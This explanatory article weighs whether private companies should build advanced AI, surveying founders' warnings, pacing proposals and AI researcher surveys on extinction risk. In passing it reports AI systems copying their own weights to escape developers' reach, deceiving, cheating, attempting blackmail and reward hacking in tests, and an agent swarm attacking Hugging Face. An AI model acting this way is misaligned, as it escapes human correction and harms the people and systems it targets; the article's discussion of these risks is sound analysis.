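# Should private companies build advanced AI? The arguments on each side, and what AI founders have warned about superintelligence

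## What the question is, and who builds advanced AI

Private companies train nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and several people who founded those companies have warned that the technology could kill everyone. The dispute over private development is about how large that danger is and whether anyone else would handle it better. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, gave one such warning in a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That December, he and Elon Musk became co-chairs of a new laboratory, OpenAI. Its funders had committed $1 billion, and Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in the founding announcement (OpenAI, 2015) that AI systems would in the extreme case match people at virtually every intellectual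 task.

Eleven years later, Altman still both builds advanced AI and warns about it. OpenAI released its newest flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman, now OpenAI's president, wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that makes humanity lose control over its own future, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A person can consistently believe that a machine is extremely dangerous and that he is the right person to build it. But the second belief depends on further premises, which people on both sides often leave unstated, partly because the terms in the debate are loosely defined.

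### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. A single AGI could keep a firm's accounts and draft its patent applications, while a chess program could do neither. Brockman and Sutskever recalled in 2015 that researchers once hoped solving chess would lead to human-level intelligence, but the work instead produced a method of searching through a huge number of moves. Definitions of AGI vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) requires human performance or better on "all or almost all cognitive tasks", which is stricter than "most", so two people can agree on everything that today's models do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Altman complained in 2015 that people also change their standards, deciding that chess or the quiz show *Jeopardy!* was never so hard once a program gets really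 good at it.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Chess engines have beaten all human players for years, but they are nowhere near superintelligent because they only play chess. A single superintelligent system would find proofs that the best mathematicians cannot, design better computer chips than the best engineers, and plan better election campaigns than the best strategists. It is unclear how long it would take to get from AGI to superintelligence. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, said in *Inside OpenAI* (Fan, 2015) that he suspected it would be quick. The step from chimpanzees to people was short on an evolutionary timescale, and he thought AI researchers might overshoot the human level just as easily.

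One reason to expect a short step is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. If each generation of models shortens the work on its successor, progress can accelerate even if no company hires another researcher. Altman relied on this idea in 2015 when he declined to say whether superhuman AI was ten or a hundred years away, because development could look slow for a long time and then "go vertical". OpenAI now tracks AI self-improvement as a category of risk. GPT-6.2 Astra is its first public model rated "High" in that category, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The rating refers to the ability to speed up the development of new AI, which is still some way short of taking over the research.

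A frontier company is one that trains the most capable AI models of its day. OpenAI is a frontier company, but a firm that sells a legal assistant running on OpenAI's models is not. A company that stopped training stronger models would fall behind the frontier within months, even though its existing products would work as before.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent, a program that acts by itself towards a goal, that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location, because it had learned to go there rather than to get the coin. Misalignment can also arise when developers reward the wrong thing. In another experiment in the report, feedback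 on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Neither case involves malice. In 2015, Altman also thought a superhuman system was less likely to be malicious than to be indifferent to people, and to wipe them out while doing something else that needed the resources they use.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. For example, a model with access to a cloud provider's machines might copy itself onto servers that its developers cannot reach, and keep running after they shut down the original. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control would require an AI system with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them against human control, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Parts of this have already occurred in the laboratory.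 In one study, a model that had the chance copied what the experimenters had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. The report judged in February 2026 that AI systems could not yet combine the necessary steps in the real world, but that judgement predates GPT-6.2 Astra and every other current frontier model.

Misalignment and loss of control can each occur without the other, though many writers treat them as nearly the same problem. They do overlap, since a misaligned system may resist shutdown to keep pursuing its goal. But the coin-seeking agent was misaligned, and anyone could have switched it off. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control if it were intelligent enough, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported. *Reframing AI Loss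 of Control* (2026) adds that enough disruption could make people lose control without any AI gaining it. People could also lose control gradually, without disruption. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose AI adviser gives good advice so consistently that the executive's whole job becomes clicking "yes, go ahead".

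This limits what a single company can promise. Even if a developer makes its model do exactly what customers want, those customers might still hand over more control than they can take back, through a series of decisions that were each sensible.

### Whether, who and how fast

People who argue about private companies and superintelligence are often arguing about different questions. Some argue about whether anyone should build it, others assume someone will and argue about who should, and others argue about how fast to build it.

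Whether advanced AI should be built, who should build it and how fast are separate questions. Someone could oppose companies building superintelligence but support a government laboratory doing so, perhaps slowly, just as they might accept nuclear weapons in the hands of a state but not a corporation. Aguirre notes that the US government has received recommendations to pursue an "AGI Manhattan project", named after the wartime programme that produced the atomic bomb. He objects to AGI in the hands of "a handful of massive private companies" racing each other with little outside oversight, but he also thinks that no existing institution could house its development without inviting attack. Rival powers would reason that the system was either out of control, and so a threat to everyone, or under control, and so a threat to them. That argument applies to governments as much as to companies, so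 Aguirre would oppose the public laboratory too.

Arguments about who should build advanced AI are easy to mistake for arguments that it should be built. In his 2015 interview with Fan, Karpathy described human-like AI as mostly a question of "when" and opposed top-down restraints on research, at least for the time being. He then asked whether, all else being equal, one would want a startling advance to happen inside a commercial company with a monopoly on the research or inside a non-profit. He preferred the non-profit, on the grounds that a large for-profit company's incentives do not necessarily match what is good for humanity. He called this a "lesser evil" argument, and it is reasonable as a comparison between two builders. But it assumes that the advance will happen, so it gives no reason to bring the advance about if nobody else is about to do so. It also loses much of its force if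 the non-profit later comes to behave like a company.

The public argument of late 2026 is largely about "pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work keeps up, without stopping development. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and OpenAI's Altman and Brockman published separate proposals within hours of each other. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* compares the two. Neither proposal would halt development, and they differ mainly over who sets the pace. Altman and Brockman want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before they cross each threshold. Amodei wants a law under which public agencies or licensed outsiders test models and can block their training or release. He would also have companies wait 60 to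 90 days before they use a much more capable model to develop its successor, specifically to slow recursive self-improvement.

Even so, a rule about how fast to build AI can end up deciding whether to build it at all. Altman and Brockman would let their limits rise as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow. If the techniques never improved enough, the limit would stay where it was and become a prohibition. How likely that is depends on details that are still missing. As Diario TI pointed out, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respect it, or what would happen to a laboratory that did not. They did suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories.

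### The companies and what they have built

Six private organisations, including OpenAI, come up throughout the debate. Three of the others have founders who came from OpenAI. Amodei worked there before he co-founded Anthropic, Musk was its co-chair before he founded xAI, and Sutskever was its first research director before he co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Several of the six have at some time been public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

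| Organisation | Founded | Founders | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | Private company; Google bought it in 2014 and now runs it as Google DeepMind |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others | Non-profit at first; now a public benefit corporation under a non-profit foundation |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff | Public benefit corporation |
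| xAI | 2023 | Elon Musk and others | Public benefit corporation at first; now part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy | Private for-profit company |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2025 | Set up by Mark Zuckerberg | Division of Meta, a listed company |

The leading models now do long stretches of professional work. GPT-6.2 Astra prepares spreadsheets, legal papers and presentations that follow the conventions of each trade. It has also modelled a car's suspension on a mountain road, animated the result, and produced full drawings and a parts list for a radio-controlled car, according to InfoCity. OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity risk and "High" for biology and chemistry. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses to combine results into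 one score. It has 65 points, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Scores are an imperfect guide to usefulness. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, judged in *AI #197* that Astra had the intelligence but had become less useful in many ways, and he kept working mostly with an older Anthropic model.

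Very few companies produce models of this class, and they release them quickly. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 12 major models between 7 October and 18 November 2026, bringing their total for the year to 44, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). OpenAI released 14 of the 44, Anthropic 12, Google 11 and Meta 7. The count omits xAI and the Chinese companies, such as Alibaba, which released Qwen4-Max on 16 November.

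The companies also decide who may use what they build. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight November releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. All are closed models, which customers can send requests to but cannot download and run themselves. Anthropic's two releases are versions of one model. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to general customers, while Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, is restricted to organisations that pass Anthropic's verification programmes and business customers of its security product.

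## What founders of AI companies have said about superintelligence

On 30 May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement drafted by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. The signatories agreed that the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the danger of AI wiping out humanity, as it does with pandemics and nuclear war. They included Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and all three founders of DeepMind. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg did not sign.

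Musk was nonetheless worried about AI. Two months earlier he had signed a more demanding open letter from another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, which asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis did not sign it.

A person could sign the extinction statement while believing that extinction was unlikely or a century away, or that his own company should keep building AI. Similarly, most people who want governments to work to prevent nuclear war do not expect one this year. The founders' essays and interviews are more informative about their views, which differ considerably.

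### Sam Altman

Altman wrote his gloomiest warning, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, before he had an AI company. He considered an engineered virus a more certain danger than superhuman AI, but thought a virus would probably leave some people alive. He argued that when programmers give a program something to maximise, it often finds a way to do it that nobody predicted. Sooner or later, someone would tell a program to survive and reproduce. Even if nobody did, a program might try to stay in existence because that helps with most other goals. He compared such a program to people who wash their hands without wishing bacteria ill. He also wrote that it might not be possible for humanity to survive the arrival of such machines.

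In the sequel, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, also from 2015, he asked the US and all other governments to regulate the development of superhuman AI. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to reveal how. Past a certain level of capability, developers might have to work only on computers without a network connection, let outsiders review parts of their code, and have a person approve each further step by self-improving software. The first superhuman system would have to watch for others like it and have no other effect on the world.

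Altman admitted that nobody knew how to build that last rule into a machine, and he doubted that the other safeguards would prevent anything except accidents. He was less worried that regulation would hand the lead to another country, because American companies had such a large head start. He also wrote that the good outcome, in which AI solves many of humanity's serious problems, was "not the default case". He thanked Amodei in particular for reading his drafts.

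On 12 January 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, Altman told a venture capital event that the good case for AI was so good that "you sound like a crazy person talking about it", and that the worst case was "lights-out for all of us" (Bove, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both...*, 2023). He did not say which he thought more likely.

That May, Altman, Greg Brockman and Sutskever wrote OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that within ten years AI systems could conceivably exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They wanted strong public oversight of the most powerful systems and thought people around the world should decide the limits democratically, but said they did not yet know how to organise such a decision.

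Altman sounded calmest in June 2025, when he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). The singularity is the point at which technological progress becomes too fast for anyone to foresee its results. He expected it to arrive gradually and feel manageable to the people living through it. He proposed solving alignment first, which he described as getting AI systems to act on what people collectively want over the long term. Developers should then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country holds too much of it. He also asked the world to start a conversation about the limits on what users could do, whereas ten years earlier he had asked for inspections and offline computers.

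Altman kept that tone into the autumn of 2026. In early September he told Axios (2026) that AI "has all gone quite well so far", and he described OpenAI's position as that of "pragmatic centrists" who avoid both blind optimism and doomerism. Within two weeks he had agreed with Amodei that the industry should pace itself. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals 'two ways AI progress could go very badly'* (2026) reports that he then named the two ways: people could lose control of AI, or one person, company or country could control a system so powerful that it could impose its worldview on everyone else.

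These two dangers call for opposite precautions. Keeping the strongest systems in a few careful hands makes them easier to control, but it also concentrates power, so Altman wrote of a "narrow middle path". He said OpenAI now prepares safety cases, written arguments that a step is safe, before some training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. He also backed independent auditors and federal safety rules, and said no competitive pressure on American companies should justify recklessness.

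The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November go further, because they would hold back even a system that did everything its developers wanted. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman acknowledged that this was not a natural position for him. He loves technological acceleration, he wrote on X, "but I love people more" (NDTV Profit).

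Altman's account of what could go wrong has changed little in eleven years, except that he now gives more weight to concentrated power. His timeline has changed completely from 2015, when he thought superhuman AI was probably still decades away. His proposed remedy is again close to his original one, with outside checks and a barrier at each new level of capability. But he doesn't give a probability of disaster in any of these texts, so we can't tell whether his estimate of the danger had fallen by 2025, or by how much.

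### Dario Amodei

On 17 September 2025, an interviewer asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. He said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Earlier that year, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had given his range as 10 to 25%.

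Amodei's 25% probably covers more than extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. If a dictator used AI to rule the world permanently, things would have gone really badly even if most people survived. Amodei's estimate for extinction alone is therefore presumably below 25%, though he has not said by how much. His two figures also add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mixed outcome. They look like round numbers he gave on stage, so the difference between 20% and 25% probably means little.

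Amodei's fullest account of the dangers is his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. It defines "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. The model can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and work on a task for days or weeks without supervision. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and robots. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, either together or on separate tasks. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

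Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, must be more capable than AGI, which only has to match skilled people. It may still be less capable than superintelligence, since each copy could be only slightly better than the best human scientists. Much of the danger would then come from the number of copies and their speed. Amodei thought powerful AI could be one to two years away, though it might take considerably longer.

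To sort the risks, he imagined that a country of 50 million such geniuses appeared somewhere in the world around 2027, and asked what a national security adviser should worry about:

- The country might have hostile aims of its own and be able to take over the world.
- It might obey anyone who hired it, including terrorists. Amodei worries most about biology. Someone with the skill to release a plague usually has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, so the people who could do it rarely want to. AI could give the same skill to people who do want to.
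- A dictator or a rogue company might control the country and use it to dominate everyone else.
- It might trade peacefully and still cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth. Amodei expects AI to disrupt half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.
- It might change the world so fast that societies become unstable in ways nobody has foreseen.

Amodei disagrees with two groups about whether AI will develop hostile aims. One group thinks that AI will simply do what its makers train it to do, and that a rebellious chatbot is as absurd an idea as a murderous robot vacuum cleaner. He answers that models have already deceived people, cheated and attempted blackmail in tests. The other group thinks that training will inevitably produce AI that seeks power. They argue that power helps with almost any task, so a model trained on enough different tasks would learn to seek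 it everywhere, including over people. Amodei considers this a vague argument that its supporters have mistaken for a proof. He says it assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal with perfect consistency, whereas real models learn a wide range of humanlike characters from their training text.

He thinks training produces many strange behaviours, some of which could be both persistent and destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or conclude that it is inside a video game where the goal is to defeat all the other players. In one of Anthropic's experiments, researchers told the company's model, Claude, not to cheat during training, but put it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, concluded that it must be a "bad person", and then began to behave destructively in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude that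 cheating was welcome because it would help them understand the environments.

This experiment can support optimism or alarm. The repair took little effort and worked, but the researchers could make it only because they had noticed the problem. Amodei thinks there are probably a vast number of similar traps, some of which may become evident only when it is too late. He writes that misalignment has "a measurable probability of happening", without concluding that disaster is likely, and that humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively.

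He also tells his readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he means the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling, and more broadly a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He complains that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people got the most attention and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks the backlash left politicians paying more attention to AI's opportunities than to its risks, even though real danger was considerably closer in 2026 than in 2023. This objection is partly about tactics, and it does not show that the people he calls doomers are wrong about the risk. His argument against them on that point is the one about characters and narrow goals.

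In January he proposed better training methods, research into what happens inside models, public disclosure of problems, and laws requiring that disclosure. He called stopping AI or even substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep developing it. He saw room for only a slight slowdown, which would be possible if democracies denied those countries advanced chips for a few years.

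Eight months later, Amodei (2026) wanted to slow down, and he gave two reasons for his alarm in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement, which he feared could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an attack in July by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The attack did little damage, but he thought one by a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could be catastrophic. He worried that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

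Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. He said models were then too weak to deceive or manipulate anyone significantly, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models worth studying and believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. This explains his change of mind since 2023 better than the one since January, because his January essay already described models that blackmailed and deceived people in tests, which gave researchers plenty to study. Between January and September, he seems to have concluded that less time was left than he had thought.

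He wants each frontier company to give outside evaluators access similar to its employees', and Anthropic committed to this immediately. He then wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from their governments. Those governments, he says, should also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November he added an outline for legislation.

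In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) responds to an objection to his whole career, that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of catastrophe. He thinks this is fundamentally wrong, because the risk depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and hold back their models, and on how societies govern them. With the right choices, he writes, the risks can become very small. He considers stopping infeasible and undesirable, but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

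Amodei can consistently reject the dice metaphor and give odds of 25% if the 25% is a forecast of what people will actually do. A doctor can likewise put a patient's chance of a heart attack at 25% and add that it would be much lower if the patient quit smoking. But such a forecast is useful for policy only alongside an estimate of the risk that would remain if everyone took the advice, and the closest Amodei has come to giving one is "very small." The exact figure matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to build at all, because one in a million and 2% are both arguably small, but many people would accept the first risk and refuse the second.

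In September, Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build technologies that could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to Hindustan Times' *AI 'doomsday' debate* (2026). He took the warning as a criticism of how fast the industry was moving, and described Anthropic as the most responsible company in the industry.

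### Elon Musk

Musk has been warning the public for longer than Altman or Amodei. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October he said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that it was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and compared developing it to "summoning the demon". He was already leaning towards regulation, perhaps at the international level. In July 2017 he told a meeting of US state governors that they should regulate AI before it did serious harm, because reacting after a disaster would be too late.

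In 2023 Elon Musk signed the letter that called for a six-month pause, and he launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year. He said at the launch that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so he would try to build it well. He planned to make an AI that was as curious as possible about the universe. He argued that it would want to preserve humanity because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them. This is a weak safeguard, because an AI could find people interesting and still harm them, just as scientists cage and experiment on mice that interest them.

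Musk told a conference in March 2024 that AI had about a 10 or 20% chance of ending humanity, but that the good outcome was more likely. The same month he predicted that AI would probably be smarter than all humans combined by 2029. That summer he supported a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. The state's governor vetoed it.

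By July 2025 Musk sounded more resigned. After releasing a new model, he said that AI would most likely be good, but that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not, because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen, Axios reported. When Amodei called for pacing AI development in September 2026, Musk answered "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). He committed to less than Altman, whose reply included a promise to let outside evaluators into OpenAI.

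### Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis

In 2011, a year after Legg co-founded DeepMind, Alexander Kruel asked him how likely it was that badly made AI would wipe out humanity within a year of reaching human level. Kruel was asking AI researchers about risk for the online forum LessWrong. "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," Legg replied, adding that he did not think anybody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He also thought that if a superintelligent machine decided to get rid of people, it would do so quite efficiently.

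Legg's range is so wide that it mostly reflects his uncertainty. A 5% risk and a 50% risk would justify very different policies, and he did not claim to know which was closer to the truth. His estimate also covers a narrower event than the ones Musk and Amodei have in mind, since it includes only a disaster within a year of the first human-level AI.

In 2011, Legg gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and he repeated that date in an October 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

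He was cautious about remedies. He told Kruel that researchers could hardly make something safe before they understood what it was or how it would work, and he feared that if large companies or governments began to panic in secret, they might start an arms race. By 2023 he had proposed that developers build systems that understand the world and human ethics well, and that reason carefully about the ethics of each possible action before they act.

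Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg and still runs it, refuses to give a probability of disaster. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a number would imply a precision that nobody has, but that the risk was definitely not zero and probably not negligible. He does estimate a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. He has warned that malicious people could use AI to do harm, and that AI itself could get out of control as it becomes more autonomous.

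His remedies are more international than those of the other founders. In October 2023 he told the *Guardian* that the world should treat AI as seriously as climate change, and respond faster. He wanted to begin with a scientific panel like the one that reports to governments on the climate. He suggested that a shared laboratory for safety research, modelled on the particle physics centre CERN, could follow, and perhaps one day an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Each stage would take more authority away from companies such as his own, which could ignore an advisory panel's findings but could have their models examined by an inspectorate.

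### Ilya Sutskever

Sutskever's warnings resemble Altman's early ones. In the documentary *iHuman* (2019), Sutskever said that advanced AI would not necessarily hate people but might treat them as people treat animals. He said that people are fond of many animals but don't ask their permission before building a motorway.

In July 2023, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and his colleague Jan Leike announced a research team to work on controlling superintelligence. They wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Sutskever and Leike set a goal of solving the main technical problems in four years, and both left the company in May 2024.

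Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 to build only a safe superintelligence and sell nothing until it was ready. He and his co-founders said this would insulate their work from short-term commercial pressure. They planned to increase capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, without committing to a particular pace.

He has since moved away from part of that plan. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that he now saw more value in releasing AI gradually, because people find it hard to imagine powerful AI and take it seriously only when they see it. He expected systems that learn as well as people do, and then surpass them, in 5 to 20 years. He hoped the first such systems would care about all sentient life. He also thought capping the power of the strongest superintelligence would help a great deal, though he did not know how to do it. A year later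 Altman and Brockman proposed something similar.

### Mark Zuckerberg

Zuckerberg is the least alarmed of these founders. In July 2017 he said that people who drum up doomsday scenarios about AI were being "pretty irresponsible", and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. Zuckerberg was then talking about products such as self-driving cars, which he expected to save lives.

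By July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg was trying to build superintelligence. In a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was now in sight. He expected the rest of the decade to determine whether it would become a tool for individuals or a force that replaces large parts of society. He wanted to give everyone a superintelligent assistant to pursue their own aims, and contrasted this with companies that want to automate all valuable work centrally and have people live on handouts.

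Zuckerberg discussed safety in a couple of sentences of the letter. He acknowledged that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, and said that Meta would have to be rigorous about them and careful about which models it released for anyone to download. He did not mention extinction or loss of control, but he wrote at length about the danger that too few people would hold the power AI brings, which Altman also fears. Distributing superintelligence widely would do nothing about misalignment, though, and it would make misuse harder to prevent, because if everyone's assistant could design a virus, the safeguards would have to hold for billions of users.

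In September 2026, after Amodei, Altman and Musk had all backed pacing, Zuckerberg took the view that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

### The founders compared

The probabilities in the table are for different outcomes, so they are less comparable than they look. Legg's is for extinction within a year of human-level AI, Musk's is for the end of humanity at any time, and Amodei's is for any future that goes really badly. Likewise, some of the dates are for AI that matches people and others are for AI that far exceeds them. A blank cell means that the founder did not give an estimate in the statements above.

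| Founder | Main danger | Probability of disaster | Timing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Loss of control; power in the hands of one person, company or country | | "Takeoff has started" (2025) | Pacing; shared limits on capability; outside auditors; federal rules (2026) |
| Dario Amodei | Misalignment; terrorism; seizure of power; mass unemployment; instability | 25% that things go "really, really badly" (2025) | Powerful AI possibly in 1–2 years (January 2026) | Pacing; embedded evaluators; legislation; limits on chip exports (2026) |
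| Elon Musk | AI that ends humanity | 10–20% (2024) | Smarter than all humans combined by 2029 (2024) | Regulation (since 2014); a pause (2023); pacing (2026) |
| Shane Legg | Extinction soon after human-level AI | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" (2011) | 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 (2011 and 2023) | AI that reasons carefully about ethics (2023) |
| Demis Hassabis | Malicious use; AI that escapes control | Not zero, and probably not negligible (2025) | 50% chance of AGI by 2030 (2025) | International panel, then a shared laboratory, then inspections (2023) |
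| Ilya Sutskever | Disempowerment or extinction | | 5–20 years (2025) | Safety research; gradual release; a cap on the strongest systems (2025) |
| Mark Zuckerberg | AI that replaces people's work and concentrates power | | "In sight" (2025) | A superintelligent assistant for everyone (2025); no industry-wide slowdown (2026) |

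## How the founders' concerns compare with those of other AI researchers

The founders' estimates of disaster, such as Musk's 10 to 20% and Amodei's 25%, are fairly ordinary among AI researchers. In AI Impacts' latest survey, about half the respondents put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 10% or more. A few prominent researchers think the chance is close to zero, and a few others think superintelligence built with today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone.

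### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace's research project, AI Impacts, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023 her team wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 of them replied, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported the results in January 2024. Each respondent received one of three versions of the question about extinction, chosen at random. The simplest asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another added a limit of 100 years, and the third named people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause.

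| Survey | Cause of extinction or severe disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023 | Future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| 2023 | People's inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 2024 | All three versions combined | 1,489 | 10% | 18.2% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. One person who answers 90% adds as much to the mean as eighteen people who answer 5%. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from AI that outperforms people were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of that group gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

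The 2023 answers are also inconsistent. Extinction through loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet respondents asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high, as they had in 2022. The most likely explanation is that the wording brought a specific story to mind, and people find specific stories easier to believe. Whatever the cause, a researcher who says 5% and one who says 10% may hold the same opinion.

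Grace's team ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Of the 19,874 people invited, 2,052 answered, and the team analysed 1,580 responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). On the simplest version of the extinction question, the median rose from 5% to 10% and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Amodei's 25% would therefore put him among the most worried quarter of these researchers, although it probably covers more kinds of disaster than the survey question did. The respondents answered 21 months before the results were published, and before the swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face.

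Estimates of timing depend even more on the wording. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, they said 2098. People might keep some jobs for humans, such as judge or priest, long after machines could do them. That hardly explains a 56-year gap, and Portfolio reports that Grace's team does not know why it is so large.

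Another problem is the low response rate, which was 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. If worried researchers are more likely to respond, the results exaggerate how worried the field is, a problem known as non-response bias. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suggested that many researchers who do not worry about AI may never have opened the survey.

AI Impacts has good evidence against the simplest form of this objection. The survey invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few left in annoyance when extinction came up. Grace's team also found that respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5%, the same as everyone else, so committed campaigners did not produce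 that figure.

Busy sceptics may have ignored the email. The 2024 survey found about 760 people who put the risk at 10% or more, out of nearly 20,000 whom Grace's team invited, and any claim about the rest is an inference. The sample also probably contains too few people from frontier companies, which publish less than they used to. This makes the results less representative of the whole field but more useful for comparing founders with everyone else.

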